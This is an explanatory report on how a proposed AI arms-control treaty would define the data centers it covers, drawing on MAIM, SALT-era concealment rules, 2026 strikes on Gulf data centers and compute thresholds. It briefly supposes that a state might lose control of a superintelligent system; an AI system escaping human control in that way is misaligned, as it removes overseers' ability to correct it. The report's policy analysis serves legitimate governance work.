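# Which AI facilities would a treaty limit on hardening and concealment cover?

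## Why would a limit on hardening need a definition of covered facilities?

A limit on hardening and concealment is a proposed form of arms control for artificial intelligence (AI). Rival states would agree not to fortify or hide the sites where they build their most powerful AI systems, so that each could watch the other's project and, as a last resort, disable it. Hardening is any step that makes a site harder to disable, such as burying it, strengthening it, protecting it against air attack or keeping a ready replacement. Concealment means deliberately preventing others from learning that a site exists, how large it is or what it does. No such treaty exists. The idea comes mainly from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI).

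Banks, hospitals and cloud companies rely on thousands of data centers, and they pay for spare power, guards and duplicate sites because outages cost them money. No state would sign a treaty that banned these measures everywhere, so the treaty has to define the covered facilities, meaning the sites where the limit applies. The intended targets are strategic training sites, where a state or company develops AI powerful enough to shift the balance of power between states. Drafters need a definition that covers all of these sites and no others.

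### Chips, computing work and power

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training creates or changes a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights. Inference runs a finished model, for instance when a chatbot answers a question. Both use AI chips, which are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The same chips can often do either job, so a data hall that runs models for customers in March may train a new model in April with little outward change.

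The total work in a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Hendrycks and colleagues plot the capabilities of AI models against the computation used to train them, from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, and report a correlation of more than 95 percent. That correlation is the main reason strategists consider computing power worth watching.

FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format common in training. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's later B200 counts as a little more than two, so 10,000 B200s make more than 20,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity use is measured in megawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and perhaps twice that with the servers, network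 and cooling. Running at 40 percent of top speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would perform roughly 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days.

Megawatts, H100-equivalents and FLOP/s describe a building and its contents, while a FLOP total describes a computation and depends on what the operator ran and for how long. An inspector can count chips or read a power meter, but has to reconstruct a training run to work out its FLOP total.

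### The case for staying vulnerable

The argument for a limit starts from the fear that a rival will build superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might develop weapons that no other state could counter, or it might lose control of the system. Other states would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would sabotage the project before it finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They describe a range of possible attacks that escalate from espionage and covert interference in training runs to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, then missile strikes, and finally threats against assets unconnected with AI. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

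The threat works only while rivals can reach the project. A state might bury its data center to escape the threat, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would go badly. Construction would take three to five times as long as for a standard data center, adding several years. Total spending would rise to several hundred billion dollars and draw money away from chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling a small bunker, and a later tenfold expansion would be close to impossible. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and rivals could interfere throughout construction. The paper includes no engineering study or worked estimate to support its figures on time and cost, so they are best read as informed guesses.

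Even if burial is a poor option, a promise not to attempt it could be useful. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rumors of fortification could frighten a rival into acting, whether or not the fortification would work. "Formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications" would therefore steady the standoff. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defenses so that each stayed exposed to the other's missiles. (The SALT agreements of the same decade are a precedent for limiting concealment, since they barred deliberate concealment from the other side's satellites.) The paper discusses these understandings in only one sentence and does not specify what counts as a fortification or which data centers the parties would have to leave unfortified.

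Hendrycks and colleagues separately recommend that states distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable use, so that nobody attacks data centers that "merely run consumer-facing AI services". They suggest inspections, openness in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, and eventually AI inspectors that could report whether a facility is creating destabilizing models without revealing its secrets. The paper doesn't connect this recommendation to the one about fortification. A treaty would have to, because the distinction between dangerous projects and everyday services would determine which facilities could be fortified.

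### A distinction without a test

*Superintelligence Strategy* contains no test for that distinction. Its clearest example of a destabilizing project is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs do AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. An appendix adds two capabilities of special concern, sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology. All of these describe what a model can do, or what its operators do with it. Analysts can learn very little about them from satellite images of a roof and cooling units, and customs officers can learn very little from counting chips. The proposed AI inspectors would help only after the parties had agreed which facilities to inspect and what "destabilizing" means.

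Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They again advised states against hardening AI development, but only "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". This wording implies that some hardening is tolerable, but the essay does not say which kinds or at which sites. It offers no test for identifying covered facilities either.

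They defend the vagueness by arguing that deterrence does not require precise lines drawn in advance. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without specifying the threshold, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Courts also apply imprecise standards such as "reasonable". In their view, states can begin with an ambiguous line and clarify it through talks or through small escalations that show where it lies.

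This is a fair account of how threats work, and it may be enough for MAIM as a whole, but it applies poorly to a limit on construction. A company planning a data center has to decide how deep to lay the foundations, how many backup generators to install and where to put the second site before it builds, and it cannot find out by trial and error whether a foreign government objects. Hendrycks and Khoja consider tax law fragile because it does without underspecified standards. A rule for builders is more like tax law than like a nuclear threat, and it would have the same weakness, because people will plan around any precise line.

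The definition also has to identify sites by something visible while they are still under construction. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. According to the 2025 paper, a buried data center takes several years longer to build than an ordinary one. If the limit applied only once a recursion had begun, the bunker would already be built.

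A definition would also help states judge what a rival's hardening means. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state hardens its project and ignores demands for transparency, its rivals will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. That inference is sound only if innocent operators would not have done the same. A cloud company may build strong walls and a duplicate site because its customers pay for them, and without an agreed scope, rivals would see the same evidence of hostile intent there as in a state's hardened project.

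### What the critics add

Critics of MAIM mostly attack its red lines, the points at which a state would act, but much of their criticism is also relevant to facilities. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis checked the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, one of which is that the deterring state can monitor the red line. He thinks a red line at automated AI research fails this condition, because such research grows by small steps out of ordinary software development and comes so late that a rival would have almost no time to respond. He also thinks the plan for inspections is circular, because states are supposed to gain transparency by threatening sabotage but need transparency to know when the threat applies.

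Abecassis's remedy is to move the line back to things that outsiders can observe, such as advanced chip fabrication or the concentration of computing power in data centers. This is the closest the debate comes to a test for facilities. He gives no number, though drafters of model treaties have since proposed some. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, he wants a line that prevents advanced AI altogether, even if some benefits are lost. A limit on hardening would let the covered sites keep running and require only that they stay visible and exposed, so it could reasonably cover more sites than a ban could.

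In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centers are unreliable proxies for AI progress, since a better algorithm can replace a great deal of hardware. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost far less to develop than its American counterparts and surprised senior officials in Washington. He adds that development is spread across many laboratories and worksites, and that breakthroughs may come faster than intelligence agencies can follow. DeepSeek-R1 does not show that superintelligence could be developed in a small building, and Arnold still wants states to track hardware closely. But his argument suggests that a definition based on size would cover large sites and might miss a project efficient enough to do without one.

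Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a launch is unmistakable and visible in time to respond. AI development has no equivalent moment, and they expect a determined state to be able to hide or protect its work, for example by using underground sites or by training across several sites at once. They take fortification more seriously than Hendrycks and colleagues do. If they are right, the limit would be needed, but it would also be harder to enforce.

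They also raise a more basic objection, that the United States need not accept mutual vulnerability. It could commit itself to massive retaliation for any attack, harden its AI projects and deliberately make them difficult for an enemy to understand. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney says that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want data centers in remote places and should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see in and need not resort to missiles, while people who prefer the race should want to harden data centers in advance and invest in distributed training. Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that MAIM dynamics will delay AI development by at least six months. So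 people who take the underlying danger equally seriously disagree about whether any limit on hardening is desirable, and a good definition would not settle that dispute.

### The official position in late 2026

Governments have not yet reached this argument. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up what Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. At the same summit, Xi Jinping urged safeguards and Donald Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a program of shared testing methods and direct alerts (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*,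 2026). Afterwards he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Press accounts of these meetings mention no position on fortifying or hiding AI sites, though this is weak evidence about what officials discuss in private. The incident channel and the exchange on testing concern how models behave, and neither requires the two governments to agree on what an AI facility is.

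### Two ways to get the scope wrong

A definition can be too broad and catch ordinary commercial sites, or too narrow and miss strategic training sites. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, describes two related errors in intelligence work. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. Or American agencies might miss a powerful new model design and fail to respond. A treaty's scope affects the odds of both mistakes because it determines which sites each side watches and which kinds of construction it regards as a breach.

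Covering too many facilities would harm their operators first. A payments company might have to give up a standby site or explain its security to foreign inspectors, and its customers would suffer the outages. Inspectors would spend time on buildings of no strategic interest, and there would be more false accusations. Industry would lobby against ratification, with good reason. Civilians would also be in danger, since a rival might treat the list of covered facilities as a list of targets.

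If the definition covers too little, a state could bury or disguise its most important project without breaking the treaty, for instance by presenting it as a commercial cloud region. The other side would have given up its own protections for very little, and it would come to suspect every large data center outside the definition. A state that cannot tell which of fifty sites matters may prepare to attack all fifty, which is the blanket sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues hoped transparency would prevent.

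Wrongly covering a facility is easier to fix than wrongly leaving one out. Operators who are wrongly covered will complain at once, and the parties can grant exemptions. Nobody will complain about a site that is wrongly left out, and the other side may learn of it only after it has been hardened. This is a reason to err toward covering too many of the largest sites, where there are few operators to burden and a single omission could matter most. For small and medium-sized data centers, it is better to err toward covering too few, because there are so many of them and each is much less likely to hold a project worth sabotaging.

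## Which protective measures are ordinary business, and which would a treaty limit?

A treaty would have to define which facilities it covers and which acts it limits there. Many protective measures are ordinary business, so each limited act needs a sign that outsiders can check.

### What operators already do

The most common protection is spare equipment. Engineers write N for the equipment a site needs at full load. If a hall needs four generators, an N+1 design has five, so any one can fail. A 2N design has eight, in two independent sets of four, so a fire in one set leaves the other running. The same notation applies to chillers, pumps and batteries. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, grades them in four tiers. At Tier III, staff can take any component out of service for maintenance without interrupting the computers. A Tier IV site must also keep running through an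 unexpected failure. Tier III sites usually have about N+1 equipment, and Tier IV sites usually have closer to 2N.

AI training needs backup power less than banking does. A training run saves its progress at intervals, so in a power cut the operator loses only the work done since the last save. In November 2025, Microsoft said its Fairwater site in Atlanta had done without on-site generators and battery backup for the AI chips, because the local grid was reliable and leaving them out saved money and time. If other companies follow, heavy backup at a very large training site will look more suspicious than the same equipment at a bank. It still won't prove much, because a company that also uses those chips to serve customers has an ordinary reason to want it.

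Cloud companies duplicate whole buildings. They group data centers into regions and divide each region into availability zones with separate power and cooling. Amazon Web Services puts at least three zones in a region. It spaces them many kilometers apart, so that one flood or fire should not reach two of them, but keeps them within 100 km so that data can pass between them quickly. Many customers also pay for a disaster recovery site in another region, with copies of their data and sometimes with machines on standby.

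Some companies sell physical protection. Iron Mountain, a records storage company, offers colocation (rented space, power and cooling for customers' own machines) in a former limestone mine about 67 meters underground at Boyers, Pennsylvania. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof has run a data center called Pionen since 2008 in a Cold War civil defense bunker under some 30 meters of Stockholm granite. Operators in the United States, China and Europe have moved into disused mines, bunkers and caves, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The rock keeps temperatures steady, the digging is already paid for, and some customers like the idea of a vault. These sites are small by AI standards, and Pionen has little more than 1,000 square meters of floor space.

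Other buildings are strong because their owners expect severe weather or earthquakes. Equinix, a large colocation company, owns a data center in Miami with outer panels of reinforced concrete seven inches thick, designed to withstand a Category 5 hurricane. In Japan, many operators put their buildings on flexible bearings that absorb shaking.

On-site power has become common because of the long wait for a grid connection. Elon Musk's company xAI brought more than 30 gas turbines to its Memphis site because the local utility could not supply enough electricity in time.

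Secrecy is also routine. Before Google built in Midlothian, Texas, it negotiated for land and tax relief through companies with unrelated names. AWS does not publish the street addresses of its data centers. Buyers who reveal themselves early pay more for land, and a published address helps thieves and saboteurs.

### Attacks on data centers in 2026

Until recently these precautions had little to do with war. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that adversaries who want to harm a rival may increasingly target data centers. Several such cases have occurred in the war that began in February 2026 after American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran.

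In early March, Iran struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (Kahn, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). Drones also damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain after Iran said it had hit them with missiles (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*). A spokesperson for Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the target "a major information-processing asset of the enemy". Iran said it used cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

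These were ordinary cloud sites, and nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes a strategy of responding to military strength by inflicting economic pain, in which data centers became targets alongside refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions. Although the attacks are therefore poor evidence about MAIM, they strongly suggest that a commercial operator may want a stronger roof for reasons unrelated to any AI race.

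The Iranian strikes also tested ordinary redundancy. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in mid-September AWS told customers it could not restore data they had stored only in one of its three Emirati zones. In Bahrain the damage reached several zones and effectively took the whole region offline. Engineers designed availability zones for accidents, which rarely hit two zones at once, but an attacker can target several. A treaty has little reason to forbid this kind of redundancy, since it failed against Iranian drones and would protect even less against a superpower.

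Iran also threatened a more strategic site, Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster near Abu Dhabi. The cluster will draw one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) and is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that on 3 April a general in the Revolutionary Guards published a video with satellite imagery of the site and threatened to strike it if the United States bombed Iranian power plants and desalination facilities. According to the caption, Iran could see the site although Google had hidden it. The location had not been public, but two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site lies near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. If Iran could find a gigawatt campus during construction, the United States and China surely can, so keeping the address unpublished conceals very little at that scale.

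### How the Gulf is responding

The Emirati government is reconsidering the design. Reuters spoke to six people familiar with the project for the report that The Straits Times carried. Four of them said the campus, originally a single site of 26 square kilometers, would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering building some of it underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Three of the six said the redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

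So one commercial project may soon combine burial, blast protection, active defense, dispersal and standby systems, which are nearly all the measures a limit on hardening might cover. Much of this is still at the planning stage. Reuters could not establish how close the Emirati authorities are to a decision, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned. The first phase will go ahead with some protection against air attack. Soon after the April threat, Ynetnews' *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning* described preparations for air defense there.

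Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that within weeks of the first strikes, investors and analysts expected business customers to store data across more locations and Europe to benefit. The Emirati research institute TRENDS argues in *When the Cloud Meets the Ground* that designers used to care mainly about uptime and fast connections and now put "physical survivability" first. It expects a shift from open cloud campuses to "digital bunkers", built underground or inside reinforced concrete.

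That shift depends partly on cost. Integrated Security Systems, quoted by Fattah and colleagues, estimates that perimeter walls and protection for servers would add about 5 to 7 percent to a data center's cost. The bunker company Survival Condo says in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* that building underground costs about twice as much as building on the surface. A concrete shelter for an average data center, roughly a city block in size, might cost $200 million, not counting power, cooling and servers. Both companies sell the kind of protection they are pricing, so the real figures may be higher.

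Even so, ten such shelters would cost $2 billion, about 7 percent of the budget for Stargate UAE's first gigawatt. Hendrycks and colleagues expect burial to cost far more, but they are considering the world's largest supercomputer. An owner who expects more missiles could plausibly decide that concrete costs little compared with the chips it protects. The extra years of construction may discourage burial more than the expense does.

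### Acts that a limit could name

A workable limit would list acts and, for each, a sign that its purpose is strategic. The table gives six candidate acts, the ordinary reasons for each, and the feature most likely to reveal a strategic purpose.

| Act | Ordinary reasons | Feature that might separate strategic use |
|---|---|---|
| Burial | Steady temperatures, cheap existing caverns, customers who pay for security | Depth of cover over the AI chips, and new excavation for a very large site |
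| Blast protection | Hurricanes, vehicle bombs, drones | Blast rating of the roof and walls |
| Active defense | Drones and missiles in a war zone | Military interceptors or jammers assigned to the site |
| Standby capacity | Continuous service for customers | A second set of AI chips, mostly idle and ready to take over |
| Camouflage | Planning rules, noise, theft | Covers that hide roofs, cooling equipment or heat from above |
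| Hidden ownership or power supply | Land prices, competitors, slow grid connections | Secrecy that lasts after opening and extends to governments |

The features that belong in the last column are like the "functionally related observable differences" in the 1979 SALT II treaty (text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists), which the two sides agreed to use to tell certain aircraft apart. These are physical features that show whether an aircraft can carry out a heavy bomber's mission, so different paint would not count. By the same standard, the depth of rock above a data hall is a good feature because it changes what an attacker can do, but a sign at the gate reading "cloud services" is not.

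Depth is also fairly easy to check. Excavation leaves tunnel entrances and heaps of spoil that satellites can see, and inspectors could compare the finished building with its plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this at nuclear plants, where it is called design information verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes similar checks for hidden rooms in AI data centers. But a limit based on depth alone would also cover Boyers and Pionen. No known commercial site in a mine or bunker comes near a gigawatt, so depth and size together are a much better indicator than either alone.

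Blast protection is harder to judge. Once the concrete has set, a satellite cannot measure its thickness, and a roof built to withstand hurricanes may look much like a military one. Observers would need design documents or on-site measurements. Operators would resist providing these, since an attacker who knew a roof's rating would know which weapon to use. Under this treaty the other party is supposed to be able to disable the site, but Iran and terrorist groups are not parties, so the governments would have to keep the figures confidential between them.

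Military air defense is a clearer sign, because companies do not normally own missile interceptors. But interceptors at Al Dhafra could protect both the air base and the nearby data center, and nobody could say for certain which they were there to defend. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities so that inspections do not expose military secrets, and rates the idea as highly feasible within one or two years. Separation would also make it clearer what air defenses were protecting. For sites already near a base or a capital, the parties could list the existing defenses and agree not to add to them. The ABM Treaty similarly confined each side's missile defenses to specified areas around its capital and one field of missile silos.

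Keeping standby capacity may be the hardest act to define. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive, so no treaty could stop a developer from keeping a backup. The developer cannot easily replace the training cluster, however. Few companies would leave 100,000 AI chips idle as insurance, so such a reserve would be a strong sign of strategic intent. But a large cloud company doesn't need an idle reserve, because it can take chips away from customers and restart the interrupted run at another site, if it has one big enough. That site would look like an ordinary business until it was needed, and a ban on standby sites would either miss it or forbid large cloud companies altogether. Drafters could reasonably limit dedicated reserves and accept that they cannot eliminate replacement capacity.

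A limit on camouflage could usefully distinguish between blocking the view from the road and blocking the view from above. Local authorities often ask for walls, earth banks and trees around a data center, and these hide little from a satellite. A cover over the cooling equipment hides more, since the number of cooling units is a clue to the load inside, but noise rules can justify one. Removing heat from the site can also have a commercial purpose. Bahnhof sells waste heat to Stockholm's district heating network, and this weakens the site's thermal signal. A fair rule would allow such systems as long as the operator reported how much heat they carried away.

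Hidden ownership differs from Google's conduct in Texas mainly in how long the secrecy lasts and whom it deceives. A company that negotiates under another name usually has no reason to keep hiding its identity once the building opens, and no commercial reason to mislead its own government. A treaty could allow this practice but require each state to tell the other, in confidence, who owns and uses each covered facility. Private power plants need similar treatment. They remove a site's consumption from the utility's records, but a gas plant still has a pipeline, exhaust stacks and a heat signature. The treaty would allow a site to generate its own electricity but treat hiding these signs as a breach.

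### The SALT rule on concealment

Listing measures one by one is laborious, and operators will invent some that the list doesn't cover. The United States and the Soviet Union tried a shorter method in their 1972 agreement on offensive missiles. Under Article V, each side would check compliance with its own national technical means, such as satellites and other remote sensors (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972). Neither side would interfere with the other's means or "use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". The article also exempts existing practices: "This obligation shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices." The ABM Treaty, signed on the same day, contained the same rule.

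The rule barred only measures that a state took deliberately and that impeded checks on something the agreement limited. The Soviet Union could hide a tank factory, because the agreement did not limit tanks. The sentence on current practices exempted those that happened to block the view, such as assembling missiles indoors. American negotiators worried about how far that exemption went. In a statement headed "Covered Facilities", where "covered" seems to mean roofed over, they stressed that Article V applied to the places where submarines were fitted out and berthed.

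The 1972 agreement did not limit hardening. Article IV let both sides modernize their missile launchers, and the United States went on strengthening its silos. The delegations did restrict the size of silos, because a larger silo could hold a larger missile. They agreed that silo dimensions would not be "significantly increased" and defined a significant increase as more than 10 to 15 percent. The agreement gives drafters a precedent for a rule on concealment and for a numerical tolerance, but not for a limit on burial or blast protection.

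A July 1979 State Department report, which the U.S. Senate printed with its hearings on compliance, describes a dispute over shelters at American missile silos. From 1962 to 1972, American crews covered Minuteman silos with shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to keep the weather out during construction and modernization. In 1973, the year after the agreement, they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet for work that included hardening the silos. Between four and twelve of these stood over silos at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviet side called them deliberate concealment, and the Americans replied that they were only for protection from the environment.

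In early 1977 the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half, but they were still about twice as large as the biggest of the old ones. The Soviets said the new version also blocked their view. They raised the matter again in November 1978, and in May 1979 the Americans stopped using the shelters. The clause on current practices had not settled the argument, because the practice had changed after the signing. According to the report, the Americans defended the shelters by citing their purpose, which a satellite could not confirm.

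SALT II reflects this experience. It repeats the 1972 wording, including the protection for current practices, and defines deliberate concealment by the intent to hinder verification. It also bans any shelter over a missile silo that impedes verification, regardless of intent. SALT II never came into force, but its drafters had evidently concluded that a general rule about intent needed to be accompanied by a specific rule about physical structures.

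The rule partly worked on the Soviet Union. Concealment around Soviet strategic weapons grew substantially during 1974. The United States complained, and by early 1975 it judged that the growth had stopped. In 1977 the Soviet Union put a large net over a test launcher, which could have hidden an increase in the silo's size. Soviet officials denied that the agreement applied, but later removed the net. This account comes from the State Department, which had an interest in a favorable one because the Senate was considering SALT II. The Senate Intelligence Committee expected the Soviet Union to continue nearly all its existing concealment and possibly attempt more. The two judgments are compatible, because a rule that permits current practices can stop concealment from spreading but cannot reduce it.

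The State Department's report describes another dispute that bears on hardening. In 1973 the United States noticed unfamiliar new Soviet silos and feared that they were illegal missile launchers. The Soviets answered, correctly, that they were hardened launch-control facilities, but the United States did not close the question until early 1977. A similar delay today would be long enough to build a data center and wear out its first set of chips.

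The other dispute concerned "heavy" missiles, which the agreement restricted without defining. When the Soviets refused to agree on a definition, the American delegation announced its own. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, which the American definition would have ruled out. Ambassador Robert Buchheim told senators in 1979 that such unilateral statements were not legally binding. A treaty limiting "fortification" would risk the same dispute if only one side defined the term.

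### Would a baseline work for data centers?

A similar clause for AI might prohibit the parties from burying, shielding, defending or hiding covered facilities, without requiring them to change current construction practices. A major advantage is that it would leave ordinary business alone. Spare generators, availability zones, hurricane-proof walls and unmarked buildings are established practice, so inspectors would not have to determine their purpose. Missile interceptors and nets over cooling equipment are not established practice, at least in most of the world.

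Data centers in mines and bunkers expose a gap in the clause's wording. A state that wanted to bury its main AI project could point to Pionen and say that underground data centers had been current practice since 2008. The clause would have to judge small colocation sites against other small colocation sites, and the largest AI campuses against each other. The state's argument would then fail, because operators have built the largest campuses on the surface.

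The word "current" causes more trouble, because current practice can change. At the end of 2025 the plan for Abu Dhabi was an open campus in flat desert, and missile interceptors or buried halls would clearly have departed from the norm. Suppose that the Emirates build the redesign and that other countries copy it. Buried, defended campuses would then count as current practice under a treaty signed in 2029 with the SALT wording, and the limit would permit most of what it was meant to prevent. Daniel Benaim, a former American official, told Reuters that changes to harden critical infrastructure were "vitally necessary" and that every country in the region would look for ways to reduce the risk. Governments that expected a treaty would also have a reason to harden early and describe the result as normal.

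This could not happen as easily with missile silos. Two governments built all the silos that mattered to SALT, and each could decide not to change its practices. Companies build data centers in dozens of countries, and they change their practices in response to customers, investors and enemies outside any agreement between the United States and China.

The parties could instead fix the baseline at a date before the strikes, such as the end of 2025. An annex would list the depth of cover, roof strength and types of air defense that were normal for the largest sites on that date, with a tolerance like SALT's 10 to 15 percent. Sites already under construction would need an exemption, like the one the 1972 agreement gave missile launchers, and the parties would have to list those sites by name to keep the exemption from growing. This baseline would stay fixed even if normal practice changed,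 but operators in the Gulf would have to leave their halls exposed to Iranian drones for the sake of a bargain between other countries, and their governments would probably refuse.

It might be better to draw the line according to which attackers a measure could stop. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can currently defend a surface data center from hypersonic missiles. A site with blast panels and drone interceptors would therefore still be exposed to attack by the United States or China, so the parties could allow these measures up to a stated strength. Deep burial and missile defense would remain prohibited for covered facilities. This rule would give commercial operators most of the protection they can reasonably ask for while preserving the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

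The line between ordinary protection and protection that a treaty would limit will not stay clear. If Iran did use cruise missiles in Bahrain, as it says, then operators there have a commercial reason to want defenses against them, but a great power might also choose cruise missiles for a limited strike. Weapons that only major powers have today will spread. The parties would have to revise the permitted strength of protection from time to time, and each revision would give them a chance to bargain for more. SALT gave that kind of work to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission. The Senate Intelligence Committee had doubts about Soviet behavior but still considered the commission a valuable forum for resolving disputes.

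Cybersecurity needs separate wording. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, defines national technical means to include cyber and signals capabilities as well as satellites and thermal imaging. Under the SALT rule, a company that improved its defenses against hackers could then be accused of impeding verification. An exemption for current practices would cover only the defenses the company already had, at a time when AI developers need stronger ones to prevent theft. The concealment clause should cover what sensors can observe from outside a site and leave computer networks to other provisions.

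## Could installed computing power mark out the covered sites?

Whichever acts the parties limit, they need a rule for where the limit applies. The most obvious basis is the amount of AI hardware at a site. AI chips are expensive physical objects that inspectors can count, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of computing power among the few properties of AI development that outsiders could verify now or soon. Many properties of the models themselves are hard even for their developers to verify.

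### Speed and total work

Drafters have used two measures of computing power that look almost the same on paper, FLOP/s for the hardware at a site and FLOP for a training run. They are related as speed is to distance:

FLOP in a run = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

A cluster of 16 H100s and a cluster of 1,600 can both complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, but the smaller cluster needs about two years and the larger about a week.

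A threshold in FLOP suits a law about models but not a rule about buildings, because it attaches to a particular model and its developer. A developer may train one model at three sites, none of which has a FLOP total of its own. The total is also zero until the training run begins, long after the structure is built.

A FLOP threshold could also miss much of what worries the strategists. In an intelligence recursion, thousands of AI systems would write code and try out ideas, mostly through inference and small training jobs. A site with half a million chips might do this for months without any single run crossing the threshold. The same site would cross a FLOP/s threshold as soon as the operator installed the chips. Peak speed is also hard to dispute, because inspectors multiply the number of chips by the manufacturer's peak speed per chip, and the operator cannot lower the result by running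 the chips slowly or leaving some idle.

The measure still needs a precise definition, because a chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on 8-bit numbers. *Article II* of the draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* deals with this by using total processing performance (TPP), a unit from American export law:

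TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

For an H100 in the 16-bit format, this gives 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. In the 8-bit format the speed doubles and the number of bits halves, so the result is the same. A manufacturer or operator therefore can't lower the figure by quoting the slower format.

### The published thresholds

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI. Four specify thresholds. One of those four limits only training runs, and the other three also give a figure for hardware.

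*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher and colleagues, sets the lowest limit. It would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The book's treaty has the same limit and calls anything above it a "covered chip cluster". Chips count together if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links or share a workload over a network. *Article II* lists some examples: three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building, a pod of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a single rack of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system (which counts as about 180 H100s) and every supercomputer.

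According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) proposes requiring a license for operators with at least 10^17 FLOP/s of computing power and prohibiting anyone from exceeding 10^19 FLOP/s. One NVL72 rack is enough to pass the licensing threshold.

Aguirre's *Appendixes* (2025) to the essay *Keep the Future Human* gives the other pair of figures, 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP/s. Once a tightly connected cluster reached 10^18 FLOP/s, its chips would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^20 FLOP/s as the ban, but in Aguirre's text this figure limits how fast an AI system may run, not the size of a site. Speed is measured as the computation behind each new output divided by the time between outputs. A large campus could therefore exceed 10^20 FLOP/s many times over if it ran many separate models, each below the cap.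 Drafters who applied the figure to buildings would change its meaning.

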